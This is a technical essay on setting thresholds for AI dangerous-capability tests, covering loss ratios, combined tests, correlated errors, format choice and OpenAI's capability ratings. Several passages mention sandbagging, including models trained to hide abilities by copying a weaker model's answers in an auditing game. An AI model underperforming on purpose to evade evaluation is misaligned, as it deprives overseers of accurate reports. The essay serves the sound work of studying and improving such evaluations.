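| Below 38 | Clear | 1 | 422 |
| 38 to 52 | Test further | 25 | 319 |
| Above 52 | Safeguards | 174 | 59 |

If the two tests' errors are independent, the whole procedure has a loss of about 201 per 1,000 models, including the second tests, compared with 318 for the best single cut-off.

Under a two-stage rule, the evaluator runs a cheap screen on every model, gives the flagged models an expensive confirmation test, and adds safeguards only if both tests flag the model. This saves money on testing, but the second test can't catch a capable model that the screen missed, so the screen needs a low cut-off.

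The confirmation test needs a low cut-off too. Suppose the screen uses a cut-off of 40 on the same scores. Among the models it flags, 39% are capable, which is above the 31% limit for a 90%/90% test with L = 20. A model that the confirmation test clears would still have a 6.6% chance of being capable, so the developer shouldn't remove the safeguards. If it removes them anyway, the loss is 523 per 1,000 models, more than with the best single test. If the confirmation test instead has the same spread of scores as the screen and the evaluator lowers its cut-off to 40 as well, the loss falls to 262.

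The three-way rule does better still, because one low score on a second test can't overturn a very high first score. Its advantage shrinks if both tests use the same weak harness or the model underperforms on both, because the tests then err together.

Fan and colleagues simulate a two-stage rule using 122,969 Norwegian mammograms. An AI system screens each mammogram first, and radiologists see only those it doesn't rule out. When the system rules out 70% of patients, the share called back for more tests falls from 3.2% to 1.2%, but the share found to have cancer also falls, from 0.61% to 0.53%. Per 10,000 screenings, that is 192 fewer false alarms and 8 more missed cancers. The change is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is less than 24 times as bad as a false alarm.

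### What goes into each cost

Both costs are differences between outcomes. The cost of a miss is the difference between releasing a capable model without safeguards and releasing it with them, so harm that the safeguards wouldn't have prevented doesn't count. Suppose safeguards cost K for any model and prevent expected harm of B if the model is capable. A false alarm then costs K, and a miss costs B − K, because the developer has at least saved the cost of the safeguards. This gives

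$$L=\frac{B-K}{K},\qquad \frac{1}{1+L}=\frac{K}{B}.$$

If safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent $210 million in expected harm from a capable model, L is 20 and the action probability is 10/210, or 4.8%.

K includes the revenue lost to a delayed release and the benefits that users go without in the meantime. It also includes the legitimate work that safeguards block, which may be greatest for the most capable models. For example, a model that can write exploits can also help a company's security staff find and fix flaws in the company's own systems. If safeguards cost more on a capable model than on other models, the cost of a miss is lower than this formula gives.

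Frequent false alarms may also lead people to ignore later flags, as Gekker and colleagues warn. Suppose each false alarm has a probability ε of causing the developer to dismiss a correct flag on a later model. The full cost of a false alarm is then 1 + εL, and the effective loss ratio is

$$L'=\frac{L}{1+\varepsilon L}.$$

When ε is 1%, an L of 20 gives an L′ of 16.7, but an L of 1,000 gives an L′ of only 91. L′ can't exceed 1/ε, here 100, however large L is. An evaluator who fears a catastrophe therefore has a strong reason to protect the test's credibility. With a base rate of 20%, for example, the best cut-off makes about half of all flags false alarms, and the evaluator could say so in advance.

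L also depends on whose losses count. In the $10 million example, a developer that pays for the safeguards but would bear only a tenth of the harm faces an expected loss of $21 million from releasing a capable model without them. Its L is therefore 1.1, and it would act only if the chance that the model is capable were at least 48%, while a regulator who counts everyone's losses would act at 4.8%.

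Asking people directly for an action probability can give a very different answer from asking them how bad each kind of error is. In the studies of tuberculosis that de Rooij and colleagues review, most doctors said they wouldn't treat a patient whose probability of disease was below 20% to 50%. Thresholds calculated from the harms of the disease and its treatment were about 2% to 3%. In terms of L, the doctors' answers imply that leaving a sick patient untreated is 1 to 4 times as bad as treating a healthy one, while the calculations imply 32 to 49 times.

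The doctors' estimates of the separate risks mostly resembled those in the medical literature, so de Rooij and colleagues think the gap arises when doctors combine these estimates, possibly because they consider a death caused by unnecessary treatment worse than a death from untreated disease. In a small study in Rwanda, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. The intuitive answers may also reflect real considerations that the formula leaves out, such as pressure on clinics.

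The right L can vary greatly within one field. In another study in the review, doctors in South Africa decided how to manage hypothetical HIV patients who might have tuberculosis. Their decisions implied a threshold of 79.6% for a stable hospital patient and 3.4% for an unstable one, because a missed diagnosis is more dangerous for someone very ill. An AI developer should likewise expect to use a different L for each danger and each type of release.

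### When nobody can estimate the cost of a catastrophe

All of this requires a value for L, and critics can object that nobody knows how much harm a missed biological or cyber capability would cause. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. It recommends including a margin of safety and accepting "good, not perfect" thresholds.

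Any margin of safety implies a value of L. In the example, lowering the cut-off by 10 points has the same effect as making L 13 times larger. A committee may find it easier to agree on a margin, as Raman and colleagues advise, than on a loss ratio, but it should know how large a ratio its margin implies.

The evaluator can also calculate how large L would have to be to change the decision. If the probability that the model has the capability is p, the break-even value of L is (1 − p)/p. The table uses a base rate of 20%.

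| Score | Probability that the model is capable | Safeguards are worthwhile if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 76% | 0.3 |
| 50 | 20% | 4 |
| 40 | 1.9% | 52 |
| 30 | 0.15% | 673 |

People who put L anywhere between 10 and 1,000 can agree to add safeguards to the first two models but will disagree about the other two. A range for L is useful only if it is fairly narrow. As L rises from 10 to 1,000, the best cut-off falls from 46.4 to 28.5, and 63% of the models that aren't capable score between those two values. If people can agree that L is between 10 and 100, only 31% of those models remain in dispute.

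Modelling the expected harm could narrow it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do this for cyberattacks, hoping to give companies a common minimum standard. They divide attacks into ten types and estimate the yearly harm from each as

$$\text{expected harm}=\text{number of attempts}\times\text{probability of success}\times\text{harm per success}.$$

One estimate of the harm from ransomware attacks on large organisations starts with 50,000 attempts a year and assumes that a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add 10%, or 5,000 more. It uses a success rate of 60%, because Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten test runs. At $4 million per successful attack, the extra harm is $12 billion a year.

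Across all ten types, the extra harm from making such a model publicly available comes to $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this with $1 billion, a figure used to define catastrophic risk in California's frontier AI law, SB-53. They use it only as a rough reference, because the law's figure applies to a single incident and theirs is a yearly total. To bring the extra harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service gives them.

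Anterola and colleagues also estimate the harm under different kinds of release. Adding safety filters to the public service lowers the estimate from $67.9 billion to $39.3 billion, and restricting access to vetted customers lowers it to $0.32 billion. Each safeguard would therefore prevent a different amount of harm and have its own L. But they assumed these reductions and did not measure how well real safeguards work.

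The $67.9 billion total is also a poor estimate of the cost of a miss. About $49.7 billion comes from high-volume crimes such as phishing, and the model includes that harm even for an AI system that never completes the simulated attack. The model estimates that such a system produces $49.9 billion in extra harm, nearly 50 times the reference figure, so the capability that the test measures accounts for only the remaining $18 billion.

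Even that figure is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues also calculate the success rate by multiplying estimates for each stage of an attack, which gives 8.4% instead of 60%, and they don't resolve the difference. Using 8.4% would reduce the $18 billion to $2.5 billion. The dollar estimate also scales with worldwide cybercrime damage, which they put at $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Together, the two uncertainties give a range from $0.5 billion to $36 billion.

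Anterola and colleagues don't estimate what safeguards cost, so their method alone can't produce L. Suppose safeguards cost $500 million a year and would prevent all the harm from the tested capability. At the bottom of the range, they would barely pay for themselves even if the model certainly had the capability. At the top, L would be 71, and a 1.4% chance that the model had the capability would be enough to justify them. The calculation shows which estimates matter most but doesn't yet settle where to put the cut-off.

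Anterola and colleagues propose a cut-off that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model needs stronger safeguards if the lower confidence limit on its rate of completing the simulated attack is above zero, given a fixed computing budget and number of trials. They want to avoid basing the decision on one lucky run, but with the exact interval they use, a single success always puts the lower limit above zero. As with Google's rule for hacking challenges, more trials make at least one success more likely, so how strict the rule is depends partly on the number of trials.

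The method produces no figure for biology. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often the attempts succeed or how many people they harm. Experts can estimate these numbers, but there is no record of attacks to check the estimates against. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what evidence a future threshold would need, including expert estimates of how much AI helps at the stages that depend on physical work and laboratory skill.

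A fixed maximum miss rate can be used even when the harm can't be estimated, and outsiders can check whether a developer has followed it if there are enough reference models. Its weakness is that the L it implies changes with the base rate. A regulator could correct this by tightening the limit as the base rate rises, though someone would still have to choose L. With the example's score distributions, keeping L at 20 means allowing the test to miss 17.6% of capable models when the base rate is 2%, 2.8% when it is 20%, and 0.5% when it is 60%.

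## Whether test conditions show which flags to trust

Under a cut-off, every flag from a test counts the same. A model may reach the cut-off with one prompt format and miss it with another, or reach it with four random seeds out of five. An evaluator who knew which test conditions produce reliable flags could act quickly on those flags and investigate the rest.

### When a condition changes what a flag means

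Suppose an evaluator runs a test under several conditions, such as two prompt formats. Write c for the condition, C for a capable model, N for one that isn't capable and F for a flag. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(C\mid F,c)}{P(N\mid F,c)}=\frac{P(C\mid c)}{P(N\mid c)}\times\frac{\text{sensitivity}_c}{1-\text{specificity}_c}.$$

The prompt format doesn't change a model's ability, so if the evaluator runs every model in both formats, or assigns formats at random, the prior odds are the same for both. One format's flags are then more reliable only if the likelihood ratio of a flag (the last fraction) is higher in that format. If the evaluator uses a new format only on the newest models, its flags may be right more often just because more of those models are capable.

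A test condition doesn't help show which flags to trust if it changes neither error rate, and it may not help even if it changes both. The table shows how different conditions might affect the 90%/90% test at a base rate of 20%.

| Effect of the condition | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Chance that a flagged model is capable | Chance that a cleared model is capable |
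|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% | 2.7% |
| Turns half of all flags into clear results | 45% | 5% | 9 | 69% | 12.6% |
| Causes more misses | 70% | 10% | 7 | 64% | 7.7% |
| Causes more false alarms | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 53% | 3.0% |

A harness that crashes half the time, whichever model it runs, would have the effect shown in the second row. Clear results would be much less reassuring, but a flag would be exactly as strong evidence as before. Doubling the false-alarm rate halves the likelihood ratio of a flag and barely changes how reassuring a clear result is.

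A random seed is only a label, so there is no reason to expect seed 7 to produce more reliable flags than seed 12 across many models. The number of seeds that produce a flag could be informative, but that number measures agreement between results. Temperature and answer format, however, could plausibly change the error rates in the same way for many models.

### A strict and a loose answer format

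Suppose a test has two answer formats. The strict one gives credit only for an answer in an exact form, such as a single file that runs. The loose one gives credit for a correct answer that a grader finds anywhere in the response. The strict format misses some capable models whose answers break the format rules, while the loose one credits some vague or lucky answers. The table gives invented error rates and the results they would produce for 1,000 models, of which 200 are capable.

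| | Strict format | Loose format |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 95% |
| Specificity | 98% | 82% |
| Correct flags | 170 | 190 |
| False alarms | 16 | 144 |
| Misses | 30 | 10 |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 42.5 | 5.3 |
| Chance that a flagged model is capable | 91% | 57% |
| Chance that a cleared model is capable | 3.7% | 1.5% |

Flags are far more reliable in the strict format, but clear results are safer in the loose one. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are justified when the probability that the model has the dangerous capability is above 4.8%. In both formats, the probability is above that level after a flag and below it after a clear result, so knowing the format doesn't change what the evaluator should do with a given result.

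At a base rate of 0.8%, the decision depends on whether the flag is strict or loose. A strict flag means a 25.5% chance that the model is capable, which justifies safeguards, while the 4.1% chance after a loose flag does not. The next table gives the decision at every base rate, with the same loss ratio of 20.

| Base rate | Results that justify safeguards |
|---|---|
| Below 0.12% | None |
| 0.12% to 0.94% | A strict flag only |
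| 0.94% to 25% | A flag in either format |
| 25% to 45% | A flag in either format, or a clear result in the strict format |
| Above 45% | Every result |

The test format therefore matters when capable models are very rare, because it determines which flags are worth acting on, and when they are fairly common, because it determines which negative results are safe to rely on.

The format with the more reliable flags can be the worse test. If a miss counts as 20 and a false alarm as 1, then at a base rate of 20% the strict format, whose flags are more reliable, has a total loss of 616 per 1,000 models, compared with 344 for the loose format. The two losses are equal at a base rate of 7.4%, and the strict format is better below that.

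Much of the difference between the formats could also come from how strict the cut-off is, which an evaluator can change without changing the format. In the earlier example with bell-curve scores, a cut-off of 46.4 gives 95% sensitivity and 82% specificity, the same as the loose format here. Raising the cut-off to 57.7 gives 69% sensitivity and 98% specificity, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 35. A score above that cut-off in the loose format would be nearly as convincing as a flag from the strict format. The strict format's advantage is that it detects 85% of capable models at that specificity, while the loose format detects 69%. An evaluator should compare the formats at the same false-alarm rate before concluding that one gives more reliable flags.

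A real test format may not have the same sensitivity for every model. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. In one analysis, they kept the models' responses fixed and changed only the rule for extracting answers. Eight models' scores changed, by a median of 1.3 points, but one changed by 79.7 points. Separately, one benchmark stopped each response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while still reasoning, so the benchmark recorded empty answers. Correcting this and allowing enough room for the reasoning raised Qwen3.6's score by 85.9 points.

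If strict formats behave like this, an average sensitivity of 85% could mean that the test works well for most capable models and barely works for a few. The average would then be a poor guide to any single clear result, which is another reason to read the failed responses. Berriche and colleagues found that none of the eight benchmarks counted following the format as part of the ability being tested, so these failures were simply errors. Their audit had no reference models, so it can't provide likelihood ratios for flags.

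### When two flags agree

An evaluator might trust a flag more if it appears under two test conditions. How much more depends on whether the two results tend to be wrong together.

Suppose both tests have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If their errors are independent, both flag a capable model 81% of the time and both flag another model 1% of the time, so two flags have a likelihood ratio of 81. If errors have a correlation of ρ among models of the same true status, with s for sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate, the ratio becomes

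$$\frac{s^2+\rho\,s(1-s)}{f^2+\rho\,f(1-f)}.$$

At a correlation of 0.5, the likelihood ratio for two flags together is 0.855/0.055, or about 15.5. The first flag alone has a ratio of 9, so the second multiplies the odds by only about 1.7.

| Correlation between errors | Likelihood ratio of two flags | Chance of capability after two flags | After two clear results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 95% | 0.3% |
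| 0.5 | 15.5 | 80% | 1.6% |
| 0.9 | 9.8 | 71% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 9 | 69% | 2.7% |

The base rate in the table is 20%. If one test flags the model and the other clears it, the results cancel out and the chance returns to 20% at any correlation below 1 (at 1, the tests never disagree).

More repetitions add little when errors are correlated. Suppose the 0.5 correlation arises because every condition gives the same result half the time and the conditions err independently the rest of the time. Three flags out of three then have a likelihood ratio of 16.1, only slightly higher than the ratio for two out of two.

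Two flags are weaker evidence of a dangerous capability when the tests tend to raise false alarms together. If only the false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, the likelihood ratio for two flags is 14.7. If only the misses do, it is 85.5, slightly higher than with independent errors. Leaked answers and tasks that are too easy cause false alarms in every format, so they make two flags less convincing. Sandbagging causes misses in every format, so it makes two unflagged results less reassuring but doesn't weaken the evidence from two flags.

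Some shared errors come from how the evaluator runs the test. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. Independently drawn answers from one model showed no detectable pattern, but one appeared when every question in a pass through the benchmark shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Using a fresh seed for each question should therefore make repeated runs more independent, though it can't remove an error that the model makes every time.

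### How far agreement has indicated truth

Tests with known answers show how often a model gives consistent but wrong answers. They mostly concern individual answers rather than flags, but they test the same inference, that a consistent result is a correct one.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, had GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer financial exam questions rather than grade answers. The researchers changed each question in up to ten ways, including shuffling the options, paraphrasing and adding irrelevant text, and made three variants for each type of change. They then examined how the consistency of a model's answers across variants related to whether its original answer was correct.

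| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent (score of 0.8 or higher) | 19,579 | 1,213 |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 |

Inconsistent results across conditions were a useful warning, but consistent results added little confidence. The models were right in 91% of all cases, 94% of the consistent ones and 66% of the inconsistent ones. Consistent results made up 92.5% of the correct cases and 60.2% of the wrong ones, so consistency multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only about 1.5, while inconsistency divides them by about 5.

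In 78% of the cases where the model was consistent but wrong, it gave the same wrong answer to every variant, so more variants of the same kind probably wouldn't have exposed those errors. Using a second model also helped less than one might expect. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 shared items, while Zhang and colleagues calculated that independent failures would produce about 45 shared errors.

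The value of agreement can also depend on the prompt. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed work by 53 participants in a graduate course, who sampled 50 answers to each of their assigned questions. The next table covers GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions. Its likelihood ratios are calculated from Ding's percentages.

| Model and prompt | Most common answer is right | Right when at least 80% of answers agree | Likelihood ratio of such agreement |
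|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no worked reasoning requested | 52% | 61% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step reasoning | 58% | 72% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1, no worked reasoning requested | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |

Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of high-agreement answers that were right from 61% to 72%. About half of that increase would have happened even with a likelihood ratio of 1.4, because the model was right more often overall. The other half would reflect a stronger link between agreement and correctness, but Ding's data don't firmly establish one. The correlation between the two rose by 0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.27. Ding also chose the main comparisons after earlier analyses and says that the p-values are only descriptive.

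Agreement between repeated runs may be least helpful on the hardest tasks, which matter most in a dangerous-capability test. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that AI agents completed 82% to 87% of tasks correctly when they followed at most two different sequences of actions across repeated runs, and 41% to 65% when they followed four or more. But on hard tasks, the agents failed in 52 of the 61 cases where their runs were consistent. The study defined a task as hard if models averaged below 40% on it, which partly explains the high failure rate. Still, an evaluator who learned to trust agreement on ordinary tasks could be badly misled on hard ones.

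Comparisons between models support the same conclusion. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce something, such as an example of a medical concept, and then judge whether it met the original request. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more mistakes that doctors had confirmed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models answer a question wrongly, they choose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of benchmarks and 60% on another. It also found that more accurate models shared more errors.

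A majority of models can be wrong on the same question. In the cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues looked for faulty answer keys among questions where most models disagreed with the key. An automated checker that searched for supporting sources examined 998 of these questions and judged the key wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%. These figures don't apply to model majorities in general, because the questions were selected for this disagreement.

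### Repeated grading

Some flags depend on an automated grader, which the evaluator can rerun on the same response. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested how stable such graders are. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, judging each pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the grader's most common verdict on that pair.

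This average combines questions with very different rates. The verdicts differed 2.9% of the time on 14 questions and 23.6% of the time on the other 15. Some gap was inevitable because Yagubyan grouped the questions by whether their rate was below 10%. But the median rates, 4% for one grader and 6% for the other, also show that a minority of questions caused most of the instability.

Grading each question a few times can help an evaluator find the unstable ones. Suppose half of the questions are stable, with a 2.9% rate of differing verdicts, and half are unstable, with a 23.6% rate. Five independent gradings will all agree 86% of the time on a stable question and 26% of the time on an unstable one. Five matching verdicts therefore raise the chance that a question is stable from 50% to about 77%.

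A grader can give the same verdict consistently and still be wrong. Yagubyan checked whether graders agreed with themselves and with each other, not whether their verdicts were correct. The graders' most common verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 questions, so if one answer really was better, at least one grader must have preferred the worse answer on some of the other seven. A second set of instructions changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and Zhang also found that a grader's instructions can change the result. Rerunning a grader with the same instructions can't reveal a mistake that those instructions cause.

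Evidence from outside the grader would be more useful. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted chest X-rays by how much five radiologists agreed on them, then tested three other radiologists against the majority view. The three averaged 95% accuracy on findings where the five were unanimous and 63% where they had split three to two. Some of this gap would appear even with good radiologists, because a three-to-two majority is an unreliable standard that they will often contradict.

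Sorting the X-rays also revealed differences that were not visible in the total score. On F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and predictive value, Gemini 3 was only 0.02 behind the radiologists overall at detecting enlarged hearts, but 0.35 behind on the unanimous cases.

An evaluator could have several experts mark a sample of laboratory plans, then check whether the model still reaches the cut-off when only the plans that every expert accepted count. If it doesn't, more marking is worthwhile before treating the flag as strong evidence. Even when the experts agree, they could all be wrong about what would work in a laboratory.

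### Conditions picked after seeing the results

An evaluator with enough data can always find a condition whose flags look unusually reliable. Medical researchers face the same problem when they search a trial for the patients a treatment helps most or harms.

León and Anderson (2026) explain in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* that when a group is chosen because its estimated effect is extreme, the estimate tends to be exaggerated. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and luck inflates the score of the best of several prompt formats in the same way. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for the search, so it contains the true effect less often than it should. With just two measurements, such as age and tumour size, and four possible dividing lines for each, their method can define up to 136 candidate groups.

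Choosing the test format with the fewest false alarms in a small sample would also make its flags seem more reliable than they are. Suppose an evaluator tries ten formats on 20 reference models that lack a dangerous ability. Every format has a true false-alarm rate of 10%, and errors are independent across formats. There is a 73% chance that at least one format produces no false alarms. On average, the format with the fewest false alarms has an observed rate of 1.4%. With 90% sensitivity, its flags would seem to have a likelihood ratio of about 64, when the true ratio is 9.

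The usual upper bound doesn't protect against this. After 20 clear results with no false alarms, the 95% bound on the false-alarm rate is 13.9%. If all ten formats have a true rate of 15%, a format chosen in advance has about a 4% chance of producing no false alarms in 20 clear results, which would put the bound below the true rate. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten is about 33%.

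AI safety tests show how large the exaggeration can be. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for the questions that best separate models with different levels of safe behaviour. They split their models at random into two halves, chose the 25 questions that seemed to separate the models best in one half, and measured the same questions on the other. The questions kept only 28% of their apparent discriminating power on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests. A statistical method that pulls extreme estimates back towards typical values reduced the exaggeration but didn't remove it, raising these figures to 68% and 76%.

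Splitting the data helps only if the second half played no part in the choice. León and Anderson (2026), in *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes*, analyse a common check in which researchers repeatedly divide a group of patients in two and ask whether the effect appears in both halves. They show that requiring this in 90% of the splits is approximately the same as requiring

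$$\text{estimate}-1.645\times\text{standard error}\geq\text{threshold}.$$

This is an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level. The repeated splits reuse the data that suggested the group and don't correct for the number of groups searched, although they look like many successful replications.

León and Anderson's correction repeats the selection on randomly reweighted copies of the data, estimates how much the search exaggerates the selected group's result, and subtracts that amount. It relies on large-sample approximations, so it would be hard to trust with 20 reference models. They also set a stricter standard for declaring any group and allow the search to return none. European medicines regulators, whose guidance they cite, judge a subgroup finding by whether there was a good reason to expect it and whether it replicates. An AI evaluator could apply the same two criteria to a test format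 that seems to produce unusually reliable flags.

### A study that could measure the difference

No research paper since mid-2025 appears to report the error rates of dangerous-capability flags separately for each prompt format, temperature or seed. The auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues comes closest, because the researchers knew which models were hiding abilities, but it concerned the reliability of low scores rather than flags. Neither varying the prompts nor having them come from different kinds of user reliably exposed the hiding models. These models were hardest to catch when the red team had trained them to copy a real weaker model's answers.

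Researchers studying this directly would first name a few conditions and the comparison that matters. For example, they might predict that strict-format flags have a higher likelihood ratio than loose-format flags, because the strict format gives no credit for vague answers. They would also set the cut-offs in advance, preferably so that both formats have about the same false-alarm rate. Then a higher detection rate in one format couldn't simply be the result of a more lenient cut-off. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues similarly set a cut-off that flagged 10% of ordinary models when they tested a way to detect models that had been told to act unusually cautiously. The method caught at least 80% of the models that were cautious only on certain requests.

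The researchers would then run every reference model in every condition. If they tested capable models mostly in the strict format and the others mostly in the loose one, they couldn't separate the effect of the format from the difference in ability. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows why good overall accuracy isn't enough to show which flags to trust. It studied probes meant to detect a reviewer's opinion of a restaurant's service. Several probes were equally accurate, but rewriting only what a review said about the food moved their service scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service.

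Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, to see how much the scores changed when nothing relevant had. A study of test formats could include a trivial change, such as an extra blank line, for the same reason. If the blank line changed flags about as often as the strict format did, the researchers would have little reason to think the strictness caused the changes.

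The analysis would estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each condition, then use them to calculate the likelihood ratios of a flag and a clear result. Finding capable reference models may be the hardest part. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) makes the same point about software that searches agents' transcripts for rule-breaking. The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends only on the number of known positive cases, which are hard to collect when rule-breaking is rare.

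The strict and loose formats from the earlier example have false-alarm rates of 2% and 18%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 108 non-capable models if they tested separate models in each format, with 54 per format. Running every model in both formats would reduce the total to about 48, provided the loose format flags every model that the strict one flags. With only 20 models, the chance of detecting the difference would be about 9%. Under the same paired design and assumption, detecting a difference between 85% and 95% sensitivity would take about 78 capable models.

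Even the larger study would measure the strict format's likelihood ratio imprecisely. We would expect about one false alarm among the 48 models, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from 0.05% to 11%. With 85% sensitivity, a strict flag's likelihood ratio could be as low as 8 or far above 42.5.

If the researchers tried several conditions and chose the best, they would need to check it on a separate set of models that played no part in the choice. They should divide the models by family, because having two versions of the same model in different sets would make the check too easy. Evaluators should apply the likelihood ratio from the separate set to later flags. A study of this size isn't currently realistic because so few independent reference models exist near a dangerous threshold. Until one is, evaluators have no measurements to justify discounting a flag because of the format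 in which it appeared.

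## How AI developers turn test results into decisions

Developers have to decide on safeguards without knowing how often their tests are wrong. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all combine test scores with expert judgement, but they differ in what they treat as a warning and in how much they decide before seeing the results.

### OpenAI's biology tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it can help a novice create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a dangerous new one, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. In May 2026, OpenAI added a separate document on California and EU law but kept this framework as its foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

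OpenAI first runs a set of automated tests on each model. Every test has an "indicative threshold", a cut-off that OpenAI chooses in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. OpenAI's top leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

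If no test result reaches its cut-off, the developer may clear the model without deeper study, so the cut-offs need to be low, as in any first screening.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of four tests for the High level in biology. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse some dangerous questions, so it also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a success.

| Test of laboratory skill | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
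|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four cut-offs after this adjustment, and OpenAI took the precaution of treating it as High. It passed the multiple-choice cut-off only because of the adjustment. The two scores on that test correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals among 60 questions. Astra correctly answered 38 of the 44 questions it didn't refuse, or 86%, so it would probably have passed the 80% cut-off if it had answered every question, unless the ones it refused were harder.

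The cut-offs are also estimates. For the unpublished procedures, OpenAI set the cut-off at the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores. If those experts were a random sample, there is a 7% chance that all 12 scored below the true 80th percentile, which would make the cut-off too low.

Setting a cut-off for each test also doesn't settle how many tests a model must pass before OpenAI treats it as High. Suppose four independent tests each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If passing one test is enough, the rule flags nearly every capable model and 34% of the others. If a model must pass at least three, the rule flags 95% of capable models and 0.4% of the others. OpenAI leaves this choice to the group's judgement.

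Astra scored below the cut-off on all four tests for Critical capability in biology, so OpenAI kept the safeguards for High capability. Astra came closest on the test of predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600. A version of Astra that doesn't refuse requests scored 0.45 against a cut-off of 0.75 on a test of which animal cells certain coronaviruses could enter.

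Three of these four tests were new. OpenAI set their cut-offs after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and called them preliminary. Because it published the cut-offs together with Astra's scores, outsiders can't check that it set the cut-offs before seeing the scores. But Astra also fell below the cut-offs on the two older tests that OpenAI was retiring, so the change of tests didn't alter the conclusion.

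### How Astra came to be rated Critical for hacking

OpenAI has often applied safeguards before it was sure a model needed them. As a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity in February 2026.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. The company based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating.

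The evidence included a perfect score on ExploitBench, where a model builds attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, a program that runs JavaScript in browsers. OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated the score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws.

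OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and the core of an operating system, without suggesting how. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted its attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It gained higher privileges on the operating system within 12 hours.

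Irregular, an outside security lab, found less evidence of dangerous capability. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also failed all seven of the hardest challenges. Those failures are weak evidence that it can't solve such challenges, because even if the seven were independent, its true success rate could be as high as 35%.

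A working attack proves that Astra could break into that target. But the part of the Critical definition that concerns unknown flaws requires exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI had to judge whether a browser, an operating system and the benchmark results were enough to meet that requirement. It published no numerical cut-off, so nobody can calculate how far Astra exceeded the threshold.

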